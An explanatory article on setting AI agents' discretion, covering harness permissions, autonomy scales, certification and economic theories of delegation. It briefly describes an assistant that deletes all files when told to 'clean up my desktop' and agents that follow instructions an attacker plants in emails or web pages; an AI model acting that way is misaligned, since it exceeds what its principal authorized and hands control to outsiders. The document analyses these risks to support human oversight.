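# How Much Discretion to Give AI Agents in Different Kinds of Work

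## What it means to give an agent discretion

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using software tools. It may open files, run programs, send email or spend money before it reports back, whereas a chatbot replies with text. People now give agents work such as editing code, arranging calendars, filing expense claims and answering customers. Each of these jobs involves choices that the instructions leave open. An agent's discretion is the set of choices it may make without asking anyone, and somebody has to set it, either deliberately or by default.

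Employers also decide how much discretion to give people. A shop may let its clerks refund forty dollars on their own but require a manager's approval for four hundred. Any clerk who can work the till is able to refund either sum, so the limit has little to do with skill. With software, the gap between ability and permission is wider, and what the program's settings happen to allow falls somewhere between the two.

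### Model, harness, tools and principal

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that decides for itself how to reach a result, in a loop of planning, acting, observing what happened and adjusting. Its example is an agent that files the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photographed receipt, pulls out the vendor and the amount, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent does not know what the cap is or which other rules might apply. It may then stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again, although no script specified that step.

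Besides the model, the system includes tools, an environment and a harness. Tools are programs the model can call for a specific job, such as reading a mailbox or submitting a form. Without them, the agent in the expense example could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is the files, websites and systems around the agent. It changes the stakes because the same agent reaches different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone. The harness is the software between the model and these other parts that runs the model's actions and enforces permissions. In the expense example, it might flag any amount over a hundred dollars, or hold every claim until the user confirms it.

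The United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* recommends evaluating the model and the harness together. A strong model can do badly on long tasks without scoped permissions and ways to recover from errors, and a weaker one can be more dependable in a harness that has them. A decision about discretion therefore applies to a particular model in a particular harness, and a company may need to revisit it after changing either one.

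The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts. There are often several, and model companies rank them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set out how its models should behave in its *Model Spec* (2025), which put OpenAI's own rules above those of the developer who builds a product, and the developer's above the user's. Anthropic's equivalent document for Claude also treats Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the users as separate principals, according to the news site The Decoder. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, text that reached the model through a tool, such as a web page or an email, had no authority by default, even if it was worded as a command. For example, an email telling the agent to forward ten messages to a stranger would not count as an instruction from a principal.

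### One action, from instruction to tool call

Suppose a user types this instruction from Pochampally's *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents ask before acting: "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." A typical harness handles it as follows.

1. The harness builds a prompt, the text that the model will work from. It contains the user's sentence, standing instructions from the developer and a description of each available tool. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it also contains a note on which folders the agent may write to and when to ask before running a command, as Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026).
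2. The model produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here the call might be `remove_file(path="Downloads/preview.png", mode="trash")`.
3. The harness receives the request. The file is still where it was. The harness can run the call, refuse it, or hold it until a person agrees.
4. If the harness runs the call, it adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes to the user instead of requesting another tool. By then it may have made hundreds of calls.

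Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own," so step 3 is the natural place to enforce a permission. Instructions in the prompt affect how likely the model is to make a request, while a check in the harness determines whether that request has any effect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating a model's choice to call a tool as a proposal that the surrounding system still has to allow or refuse.

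Checks on an agent's actions don't cover every tool equally. Codex confines commands run through its own shell tool, but tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, and their actions are usually complete before the developer's software can check them. A company may therefore believe it checks every action when it checks only those that pass through its own code.

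### Capability, access and authorization

An agent's capability is what it can do, its access is what the software lets it do, and its authorization is what the principal has allowed it to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) mentions a research agent that can construct a valid request to a stockbroker but has no authority to place an order. This agent has capability without authorization, and the example would separate all three if it also specified whether the software lets the agent send the request.

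An investor asks an agent to research a company. The model can write a buy order, so the agent has the capability to trade. It also has access, because the brokerage connection that supplies share prices accepts orders under the investor's login. But the investor asked only for research, so a buy order would be unauthorized even if it went through and the shares doubled the next day. If the investor had instead written "buy ten shares" but connected only a price feed, the agent would have authorization without access. With both, it could still confuse two companies with similar names, which is a failure of capability that changing its permissions would not fix.

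*ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for autonomous robots, treats capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and its setting. A robot that runs unattended in a warehouse keeps its abilities when someone moves it to a care home, but its authorization to work unattended does not carry over. *ARC* also asks for more evidence as autonomy rises, because a system working alone can go on making errors for longer before anyone checks. Capability gives a principal a reason to grant authority, but the system has no authority until the principal grants it.

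Access is easier to mistake for authorization, because a service often has nothing else to go on. An agent may hold a valid token, a digital credential that the service accepts, and still lack authority for the request it is making, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out. (The vocabulary can add to the confusion. In computer security a "capability" is itself a form of access. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), for example, uses the term for a signed record of who the agent is, who granted the access, which resource it covers and within what limits.)

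Discretion is narrower than authorization. In Claude's apps, a user can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval", or "block". For example, a user might let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. The agent may end up doing both, but only reading the calendar is within its discretion.

But these settings apply to a kind of action regardless of what task the user has given the agent. Suppose the user has set calendar edits to "always allow" and then writes, in another of Pochampally's examples, "Review my calendar for conflicts tomorrow and tell me what you find." Every check in the harness would allow the agent to move a meeting, but doing so would go beyond what the user asked for.

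*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how independently an agent works separately from what it is able to do. An agent with only a calculator can run all day without supervision, and one with many powerful tools can stop for advice before each step. The distinction matters when developers upgrade a model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these become outdated as models improve. That is a good reason to remove a restriction that made up for weak skills, but not one that records what the principal allowed, and the two can look identical in a configuration file.

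### The same words, different permission

Suppose an agent told to "clean up" finds a generated thumbnail, preview.png, in the Downloads folder. It can move the file to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. "Clean up" could mean either, and the same tool may well do both, depending on a single argument. Even so, the agent can reasonably move the thumbnail to the Trash without asking, but it should ask before deleting it permanently.

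The reason is that a user who gives a general instruction permits the ordinary ways of carrying it out, and that permission covers a method less well the more the method puts at risk for no extra benefit. Moving the files to the Trash and deleting them permanently both tidy the folder. But the agent may be wrong about which files count as "generated", and one of them may be a chart that took somebody an afternoon to make. Someone who notices in time can restore the chart from the Trash in a few clicks, but permanent deletion would lose the afternoon's work. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* gave a cruder example of this failure, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

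The user could have specified what to do with each of three files. For three thousand, writing those instructions would take longer than doing the job, and a rule by file type would miss the occasional exception that matters. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that instructions can't cover every case. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, calls for good judgment where instructions leave gaps, within the bounds of human intent and oversight. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules.

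*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* starts instead with a ceiling on the agent's authority. The principal declares this ceiling, and neither the agent's competence nor its assigned role can raise it. The two approaches are compatible if the agent uses its judgment only below the ceiling. The investor's agent may decide which company reports to read and how far back to go, but however good its judgment, it may not make a purchase when it was asked only for research.

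An agent that stops to ask may be missing permission or missing a fact, and the two need different answers. If it asks "May I permanently delete this file?", it needs permission, and a yes is enough. But if the user has asked it to archive "the final report" and two files have that name, it needs the user to tell it which one they meant, rather than just say yes.

### Features that change how much permission an action needs

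The thumbnail case depends on whether the user can undo the action. Other features matter too, including whether the principal requested the action, as the calendar example showed. Moving a meeting on instruction is routine, but an agent that moves it because it spotted a conflict is doing something different, even though the tool call is the same.

The harm a mistake would do also matters. It depends on what the agent is acting on, which the agent often has to find out for itself. How alarming the verb sounds is a poor guide, since "permanently deleting" a disposable cache file does no harm, while "removing" the only copy of a thesis does a lot.

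Whether anyone can undo an action depends on the circumstances as well as the action. A deleted database is recoverable if a backup exists, and a file in the Trash is recoverable for only 30 days. Many actions are reversible only if someone notices the mistake in time. Email is harder to take back because other people see it. A draft that promises a client a price commits nobody while it stays private, but once the client has read it, a correction does not restore the earlier position.

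The remaining feature is how easily someone can check the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts formal proofs, which a program can verify, with open-ended research, which requires a trusted delegate or laborious oversight. Easy checking also makes the ability to undo more useful, because an error that nobody finds within the 30 days becomes permanent.

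### Setting the limits, and the cost of setting them badly

Principals can turn these considerations into settings through devices such as scope limits, approval thresholds and escalation rules. A scope limit restricts the tools, data, money or systems an agent can use, for example by letting it change files only in Downloads. An approval threshold is the amount, level of risk or type of action beyond which someone else must agree first, like the hundred-dollar limit for expenses. An escalation rule says when an agent must stop and pass a decision to someone with more authority, such as when company policy does not cover a claim. A scope limit in the harness holds regardless of what the model produces, but an escalation rule may depend on the model recognizing that the rule applies, which makes it more flexible and less certain.

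An agent with too much discretion can cause harm by misreading an instruction and acting on it before anyone can object, or by following text that an attacker has planted in an email or a web page. The more tools the agent can use, the more damage either failure can do.

An agent with too little discretion is less useful. A person who must approve each of sixty file moves may save little time by delegating them. This loss is harder to notice than a deleted database because it consists of time not saved and tasks never delegated. Frequent approval requests also don't reliably improve safety. Anthropic reports that when a task requires dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the requests. If a user clicks "yes" without reading, the agent has more discretion in practice than its settings grant.

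## Scales of autonomy and what they leave out

A company can assign an AI agent an autonomy level instead of ruling on each action separately. The level is a step on a scale of how far the agent works without human involvement. Engineers wrote early scales for undersea robots and cars, and researchers have since written several for AI agents. Most run from full human control to none, but they measure different things, so the same agent can rank high on one scale and in the middle of another.

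### Ten ways to divide a decision

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied people who controlled underwater vehicles remotely while a computer did part of the work. They described ten ways to divide a decision between the person and the computer. Later writers usually reprint a condensed version, roughly as follows.

1. The computer offers no help.
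2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always tells the human.
8. It acts, and tells the human if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the human if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts, ignoring the human.

For delegation, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. If the human doesn't respond, a level 5 system does nothing and a level 6 system goes ahead. From level 7 upward, the levels differ mainly in what the human finds out afterward. None of the ten levels depends on what the action is, so dimming a lamp and cutting a cable could both be level 7.

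A single number also hides which part of the work the computer does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, they split the work into four stages (acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and implementing it) and gave each stage its own level of automation. An investor's agent might have a high level for watching prices, analyzing them and placing orders, but a low level for choosing trades, which it leaves to the investor. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An investor who no longer follows prices, for example, has to judge recommendations without having seen the data behind them.

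The best-known scale today is J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that defines six levels of driving automation. At level 0 the driver does all the driving. A level 1 car helps with either steering or speed and a level 2 car with both, but the driver must still watch the road. At level 3 the car drives itself under stated conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver must take over when alerted. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over, but it also drives itself only under stated conditions. A level 5 car can drive itself without such restrictions.

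Those conditions matter a great deal, since a shuttle that circles one campus at walking pace can be level 4, while a car that can drive itself on most motorways is level 3 if it needs a driver as backup. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the driving levels to AI agents in 2025, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents this adaptation alongside several other scales. At the adaptation's fourth level, the agent performs all tasks in certain circumstances and the principal keeps oversight outside them. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) has a similar scale from 0 to 5, on which a level 3 agent decides when to hand control back.

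The analogy with cars is weakest when something goes wrong. A car can usually stop safely at the roadside, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

### Levels defined by what the user does

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. To show that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, the paper describes how an agent with the same model, tools and computer would handle one request at each level. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

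At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and opens the reports while the agent suggests search terms, summarizes a page on request and completes lines of code. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, perhaps choosing to do the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent. The user can change the agent's work directly or take over at any point.

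At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent runs the project and asks the user for expertise and preferences, such as which areas of the literature deserve a closer look. The user can pause the agent and request changes but may have no way to take control. At level 4, the user is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when it is stuck or needs consent for something consequential. Before writing a report, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent would pick a bulleted format and ask the user to confirm.

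At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch but can't otherwise intervene.

The level doesn't measure how much the agent can reach, which Feng and colleagues treat as a separate property called agency. A level 5 agent in a sealed simulation may therefore be much less dangerous than a level 3 agent connected to a company's payroll. They also point out that neighboring levels can carry similar risks in practice, as when a level 4 agent needs only one easy approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone. They list meaningless approvals as an unsolved problem at level 4, along with the difficulty of recognizing which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

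### Certifying a level

Feng and colleagues propose using their levels in autonomy certificates. A certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. An outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit evaluator, would issue it. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body would run private tests before deciding.

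Other developers could read the certificate before connecting their own agents to this one, since a group of only level 1 agents would get nothing done while each waited for instructions. A change to the agent or its environment could invalidate the certificate. For example, a new tool for editing a database creates new situations in which the agent should ask, so the developer would have to apply again, perhaps through a quicker review if the change was minor.

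The certificates need a way to measure autonomy, but the proposed test has a problem. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it is level 5. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the tasks with increasing user involvement, starting with simple approvals, until the agent reaches that rate. Its level depends on the least involvement it needed.

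But an agent can need help without asking for it. A weak agent that never consults anyone would fail the first round and so miss the level 5 rating, even though in use it would continue alone and make mistakes. The test therefore makes the rating depend on capability, which the scale was designed to exclude. A certifier worried about unsupervised mistakes would also need to record whether the agent stops when it should.

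### ExxonMobil's two ratings

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that ExxonMobil built for its own AI reviews. The framework gives each system separate ratings for what it can do and what it is allowed to do.

| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called, as an image classifier does | Run one bounded task when a person calls it |
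| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Recommend, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a defined task | Carry out multi-step work under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, with no approval of single steps |
| 5 | Run and adapt a whole operation | Make decisions within policies that people set in advance |

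Reviewers first rate a system's capability, which limits its autonomy level, so a C3 system can go no higher than A3. They then ask whether the risk at a given level is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If it isn't, they consider a lower level. They stop at A1, and a system that is too risky even there needs a redesign before anyone deploys it. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to fall between A1 and A3.

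Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "acceptable". The framework has no formula for this and relies on risk questionnaires the company already used. Another company would have to use its own questionnaires and could arrive at a different level for the same system.

The reviewers applied the procedure to ExxonMobil's data engineering agent, which looks for gaps in a data platform that takes in live readings from drilling sensors. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent has one specialist agent find the gap and another read the logs to work out the cause, then triggers a repair job through a third. Each specialist is C3 on its own, but the reviewers rated the whole system C4 because together the parts turn a broad goal into a sequence of steps.

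The system could therefore have run at A4, but the company held it at A3, where a person monitors outcomes and approves consequential actions. A repair job that fills in missing data can corrupt other systems that depend on it, waste computing resources or introduce unnoticed errors. The reviewers also considered A2 workable, where the agent recommends repairs and people run them. The company can move between A2 and A3 as its ability to undo repairs improves.

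They chose A3 partly because people can check the results against reliable records and reverse the repairs. That argument is weaker for the unnoticed errors, because a team can reverse a bad repair only after finding it, and by then other systems may have used the data for weeks.

A second system, for oil field engineers, got a stricter limit. It searches about 20,000 field reports a year and helps them choose equipment sizes. The reviewers rated it C3 but held it at A2, so it only advises. Nobody can correct the size once the equipment is down the well, and there is often no independent record to check the system's conclusions against. Zheng and colleagues present the two deployments as proof that the framework manages risk, but they give no error rates or incident data for either. The cases do show that a company can restrict a capable system's autonomy and record its reasons.

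### One agent on seven scales

Suppose an employee has an AI agent that handles expense claims. It files claims of up to $100 and tells the employee, who can withdraw them until payroll runs on Friday. For larger claims, it fills in the form and waits for approval. This week it has a $60 taxi fare and a $400 hotel bill to process.

Lassiter and Bent's survey includes two more scales. Morris and colleagues (2023) defined levels by whether the AI acts as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a four-step scale based on whether a person carries out the action, approves it, can stop it or has no part in it. The placements below are an interpretation of the published definitions, and another reader might move one or two.

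| Scale | What it measures | Taxi, $60 | Hotel, $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who decides, and what the human learns | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | The same, for each stage of work | High at all four stages | High, except at selecting the action |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, from SAE | Which tasks the system does alone, and when | 4 of 5, "high autonomy" | Outside the circumstances in which it acts alone |
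| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | 1 or 4 of 5 | 1 or 4 of 5 |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 4 of 5, approver | 4 of 5, approver |
| OECD | Whether a person can approve or stop the action | "Medium-action autonomy" | "Low-action autonomy" |
| ExxonMobil | What the system may do | A3 | A3 |

The hotel bill rates as low autonomy on the OECD scale, but the agent handling it is level 4 on Feng's. The OECD scale rates the single action, and here the agent must wait before acting. Feng's scale rates the whole relationship, in which the agent contacts the employee only about large claims. Both ratings are accurate, but a manager who saw only one would misjudge either the agent's overall autonomy or its discretion over the hotel bill.

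ExxonMobil's A3 combines arrangements that other scales separate. It allows an action if a person approves it, if people can reverse it or if some other safeguard limits the damage. The taxi claim qualifies because the employee can withdraw it, and the hotel claim because the employee approves it. The employee could not tell from the A3 label alone which claims to expect questions about.

On Morris and colleagues' scale, an agent's level depends on how broadly the task is defined. If the task is the whole business trip, an agent that files the expenses is a tool for a dull subtask, which is level 1. If the task is only filing expenses, the same agent leads and the person gives feedback, which is level 4. The labels can also mislead. A "consultant" on this scale is an AI that helps when called on, whereas on Feng's scale the consultant is the user and the agent does most of the work. A company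 policy that permitted "consultant-level agents" could refer to either.

The scales also rate simple programs differently. Feng's scale can rate the unsupervised calculator agent as highly autonomous. In ExxonMobil's framework, a system that only returns results when called is C1 and can be rated no higher than A1. ExxonMobil's levels rise as the work broadens and as people become less involved, from a single task at A1 to a whole organization's operations at A5, so no level fits a program that does one trivial thing with complete independence.

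### The case against levels, and the replies

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a US Defense Science Board task force of independent advisers urged the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. The task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and found them little help to designers. One reason was that a mission involves many functions running at once, only some of them delegated to the computer. A drone might hold its course by itself while an operator points the camera and a commander decides what to look for, so no single level describes the drone even at one moment of its flight. The division can change again at landing.

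The task force also objected to how people used the levels. Military programs had treated them as roadmaps and built functions to reach the next level, without considering what combination of people and machines would do the job best. The resulting designs worked poorly in unexpected situations and needed extra staff to fill the gaps. A level assigned to a drone would also leave out problems far from the vehicle. For example, the growing volume of data from Predator drones raised the number of analysts needed by 30%, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot.

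The Defense Science Board proposed replacing levels of autonomy with three questions about each design: who in the chain of command uses a function, how the division of work changes during a mission, and what trade-offs the design makes. One such trade-off is between performing best in expected situations and being able to adapt to unexpected ones.

Sheridan has made a similar complaint about how the original scale is used. In a 2018 article quoted by Canellas and Haga (2020), he wrote that levels were never "a prescription for designing automation", and gave the US government's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that didn't suit their context. The Defense Science Board likewise read the early scale as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were working together at a given time.

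Researchers debated the idea in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue opened with an article by David Kaber that questioned the assumptions behind frameworks of types and levels of automation. Wickens (2017) replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that designers could simplify or extend the model to address some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness.

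Levels order systems from less automated to more, which makes it possible to state and test an important trade-off. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, argues that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and be able to take over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports such a test, which compared several degrees of automation in a control task instead of giving each function entirely to the human or the machine. The intermediate levels were appealing partly because they might keep the operator involved.

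Endsley's point is also a problem for anyone who treats a middle level of autonomy as safe. Many designs nominally let the user take over, but the level doesn't measure whether a user who has watched an agent succeed two hundred times will be ready to do so on the next attempt.

Another defense of such scales is that they are practical. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts Feng's five levels to sort companies' agents by risk, cites the driving levels as evidence that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. Zheng and colleagues argue that lawyers and risk officers, not just engineers, have to apply a framework, and that people will ignore one that is too complicated. They considered five levels sufficient to tell systems apart without making the framework too complicated to use.

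These replies answer the objection about roadmaps fairly well. ExxonMobil's reviewers don't treat A5 as a goal, and they can lower a system's level without implying that it has become worse. The objection that one agent needs several levels is harder to answer. A company can assign levels to actions instead of agents, as the expense example does with its two sizes of claim, and it can allow a higher level in a test system than in a live one. That works for an agent with a few tools, but with fifty tools, several environments and a spending limit, the list of levels becomes a list of permissions, and the company might as well write the permissions directly. A level is then too coarse to be the setting, though it is still useful as a ceiling or as a quick way to tell a colleague roughly how an agent works.

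### Whether to build the top level

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) compared the benefits and risks of agents at different levels of autonomy and concluded that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They were most concerned about safety, because safety failures can kill people and damage other things people value, such as privacy. They favored systems that leave people with some control.

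How much this position would rule out depends on what "fully autonomous" means. The top level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale is a model that creates and runs new code. Feng and colleagues' top level, level 5, is a system whose user can intervene only by switching it off. A coding agent that writes and runs a program after its user approves the plan fits the first description but not the second. The scales also lead to different answers about whether fully autonomous agents exist. Lassiter and Bent report that none are in operation yet. Feng and colleagues had already placed two systems at level 5 in June 2025, Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates research. The Defense Science Board rejected the category, arguing that people supervise every system to some degree.

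Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, since small errors can build up over many steps with nobody to correct them. They make exceptions for closed environments, such as simulations, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world, and for work so complex that a person who intervened would make the result worse.

The first exception is consistent with Mitchell and colleagues' concern about harm to people, provided the environment really is closed. The second conflicts with it, because people who can't follow the work well enough to improve it may also be unable to tell when it has gone wrong and the agent should be switched off. A developer who relies on this exception would need another way to check the results, such as a program that can verify the answer without tracing the agent's steps.

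## How organizations decide how much to delegate

A company that writes an AI agent's permissions directly still has to decide where to set each limit. Economists have studied the same question about people for more than forty years. In their usual setup, a principal delegates a decision to an agent who knows more about the situation but wants a slightly different outcome. A branch manager, for example, knows the local market better than head office does, but may also like running a bigger branch. If head office restricts the manager's choices, it prevents some bad decisions and some good ones.

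### A spending limit, worked through

The research began with Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980). In the standard version of the problem, the principal can't influence the agent with bonuses or fines and can only decide which choices to allow.

Suppose an employee buys equipment for jobs that each need between $0 and $1,000 worth. The right amount for a job is θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.6 means $600. Every value of θ is equally likely, and only the employee knows the true one. The principal's loss is the square of the gap between θ and the amount spent, so a $200 error is four times as bad as a $100 error. The employee likes slightly better equipment and always wants to spend $100 more than the right amount. This fixed difference is called the bias, b, and equals 0.1 on the same scale.

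If the principal sets no limit, the employee overspends by $100 every time, and the loss is 0.1², or 0.01. If the principal ignores the employee and picks one amount for every job, the best choice is $500, and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The best rule lets the employee spend anything up to 1 − b, which is $900. In four jobs out of five, θ is below 0.8, so the employee wants less than $900 and the loss is still 0.01. In the remaining fifth, the employee spends exactly $900, and the loss averages 0.0033. The expected loss is therefore about 0.0087. For any b up to one half, it is b² − 4b³/3.

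The cap is $900 because that is the amount the principal would choose knowing only that the employee had reached the cap. The right amount is then somewhere between $800 and $1,000, which averages $900. A cap of $700 would bind whenever the job needed more than $600, but those jobs need $800 on average. The expected loss would rise to 0.015, which is worse than having no cap.

The spending cap does less than a manager might expect, because in most jobs it doesn't prevent the routine $100 of overspending. Letting the employee choose cuts the expected loss by 0.073, and adding the cap cuts it by another 0.0013. The cap is more valuable when the employee's bias is larger, but the manager should still base it on the largest legitimate purchases, since a limit near the typical purchase would block too many good ones.

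### Taking advice instead

The principal could also keep the decision and ask the employee how much each job needs. But an employee who wants an extra $100 has a reason to exaggerate, and a principal who knows this will discount the figure. In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Wolitzky (2024) works through the standard analysis of this problem, which Crawford and Sobel published in 1982. If the amount needed can fall anywhere in a continuous range, the principal can believe only rough statements about it.

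With a bias of $100, the employee can credibly say only whether a job is small or large, with the boundary at $300. The principal then spends $150 on small jobs and $650 on large ones. An employee whose job needs exactly $300 would like to spend $400, halfway between those two amounts, and so gains nothing by lying. The expected loss is 0.031, more than three times the loss from letting the employee decide.

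| Employee's bias | Best cap | Loss with best cap | Loss with no cap | Loss when taking advice | Loss when deciding uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $900 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| $200 | $800 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| $300 | $700 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| $500 | $500 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) showed that a principal does better to delegate than to take advice unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the table, delegation without a cap does better than advice at biases of $100 and $200 but worse at $300, where the employee's advice is worthless.

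Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest with the agent is extreme. An agent who expects vetoes can adjust proposals to get them approved, so the principal learns less from them.

Real advisers are more honest than this theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), a manager and a worker had to choose one of three projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favorite paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, the worker's favorite paid the reverse, and a compromise paid each of them 80. The manager could ask for advice, or could delegate the choice to the worker with or without ruling out some projects.

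Managers who delegated allowed fewer projects as the fourth situation became more likely, as the theory predicts. But managers' choice between delegating and relying on workers' advice did not vary consistently with how well their interests aligned. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted it mainly when those interests conflicted, so advice was more useful than the simpler predictions implied. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest number of trusting managers may be enough to make truthful advice worthwhile even for self-interested workers.

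### When nobody knows which cases are common

The $900 cap is best only if every amount is equally likely. A company entering a new market, or giving an agent a new kind of work, may not know which cases will be common. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal in this position who judges each rule by its worst possible case.

If the rule has to be fixed in advance, no partial limit can reduce the worst-case loss below what the better of complete freedom and no freedom achieves. The principal should give the agent complete freedom when the bias is at most half the range, and none when it is larger. In the equipment example, the worst-case loss is 0.01 with or without the $900 cap, because the employee still overspends by $100 on ordinary jobs. The cap reduces only the average loss, which the principal can't calculate without knowing how often large jobs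 come up. A $700 cap is much riskier, since it would produce a loss of 0.09 on a job that needs the full $1,000.

The principal can do better by varying the rule at random. He and colleagues show that the best random rule always offers one default amount, always forbids a range just above it, and sometimes allows a range of larger amounts whose floor and ceiling vary. With a bias of $500, the default is about $408 and nothing between $408 and $592 is ever available. An employee with a small job would like slightly more than $408 but will turn down the next amount on offer because it is too high, while an employee with a large job will take it. Randomizing lowers the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17.

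Few managers would set a purchasing limit by lottery, but organizations already use rules with a similar gap between a routine limit and a much higher one. A dean may let a department make a standard salary offer but approve a much higher range only for an exceptional candidate. According to He and colleagues, the rule also resembles capital budgeting, in which a project stays at its routine funding level until it passes a review and then gets access to much larger sums.

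The improvement depends heavily on the size of the bias. At a bias of $100, the formula gives an improvement of about 0.01% over complete freedom, which would not justify the trouble. The gap is worth considering when an agent's preferences differ a lot from the principal's.

### Formal and real authority

A principal who reserves decisions above a set limit may still not control them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have limited control over a board of directors, and top executives may dominate the board yet approve whatever their own divisions propose.

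In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager and a worker both investigate a set of possible projects, and each learns either how good all of them are or nothing at all. A manager who holds formal authority and knows how good the projects are picks the best one for the company, whatever the worker recommends. A manager who has learned nothing approves the worker's proposal, because picking blindly could be much worse. In that case, the worker has real authority without formal authority.

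When the manager and the worker both know the answer, a worker with formal authority will choose a personal favorite over the project that is best for the company. But the worker also has more reason to investigate, because nobody can overrule the result. Suppose the manager finds the best project half the time, and the worker's favorite is worth 80% as much to the company. The worker's search succeeds 40% of the time when the manager can overrule it and 70% when the manager can't. Keeping authority then yields 66% of the best project's value on average, and delegating it yields 71%. If the worker's search still succeeded only 40% of the time after delegation, delegating would yield 62%, so all of the gain in this example comes from the worker's extra effort.

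Aghion and Tirole concluded that principals should keep the decisions they already understand well from experience and delegate those that matter little to them but a lot to the agent, as well as those on which they can trust the agent. This fits how many large companies work. Divisions usually control their own purchasing and manufacturing, while headquarters keeps decisions that affect other divisions, such as advertising and bargaining with unions.

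Real authority can also shift without any change to the rules. A manager with too many subordinates has less time to investigate each proposal and approves more of them unexamined. Urgency has the same effect, since delaying a product with a short life loses money. Users who approve an agent's requests without reading them give up real authority in the same way.

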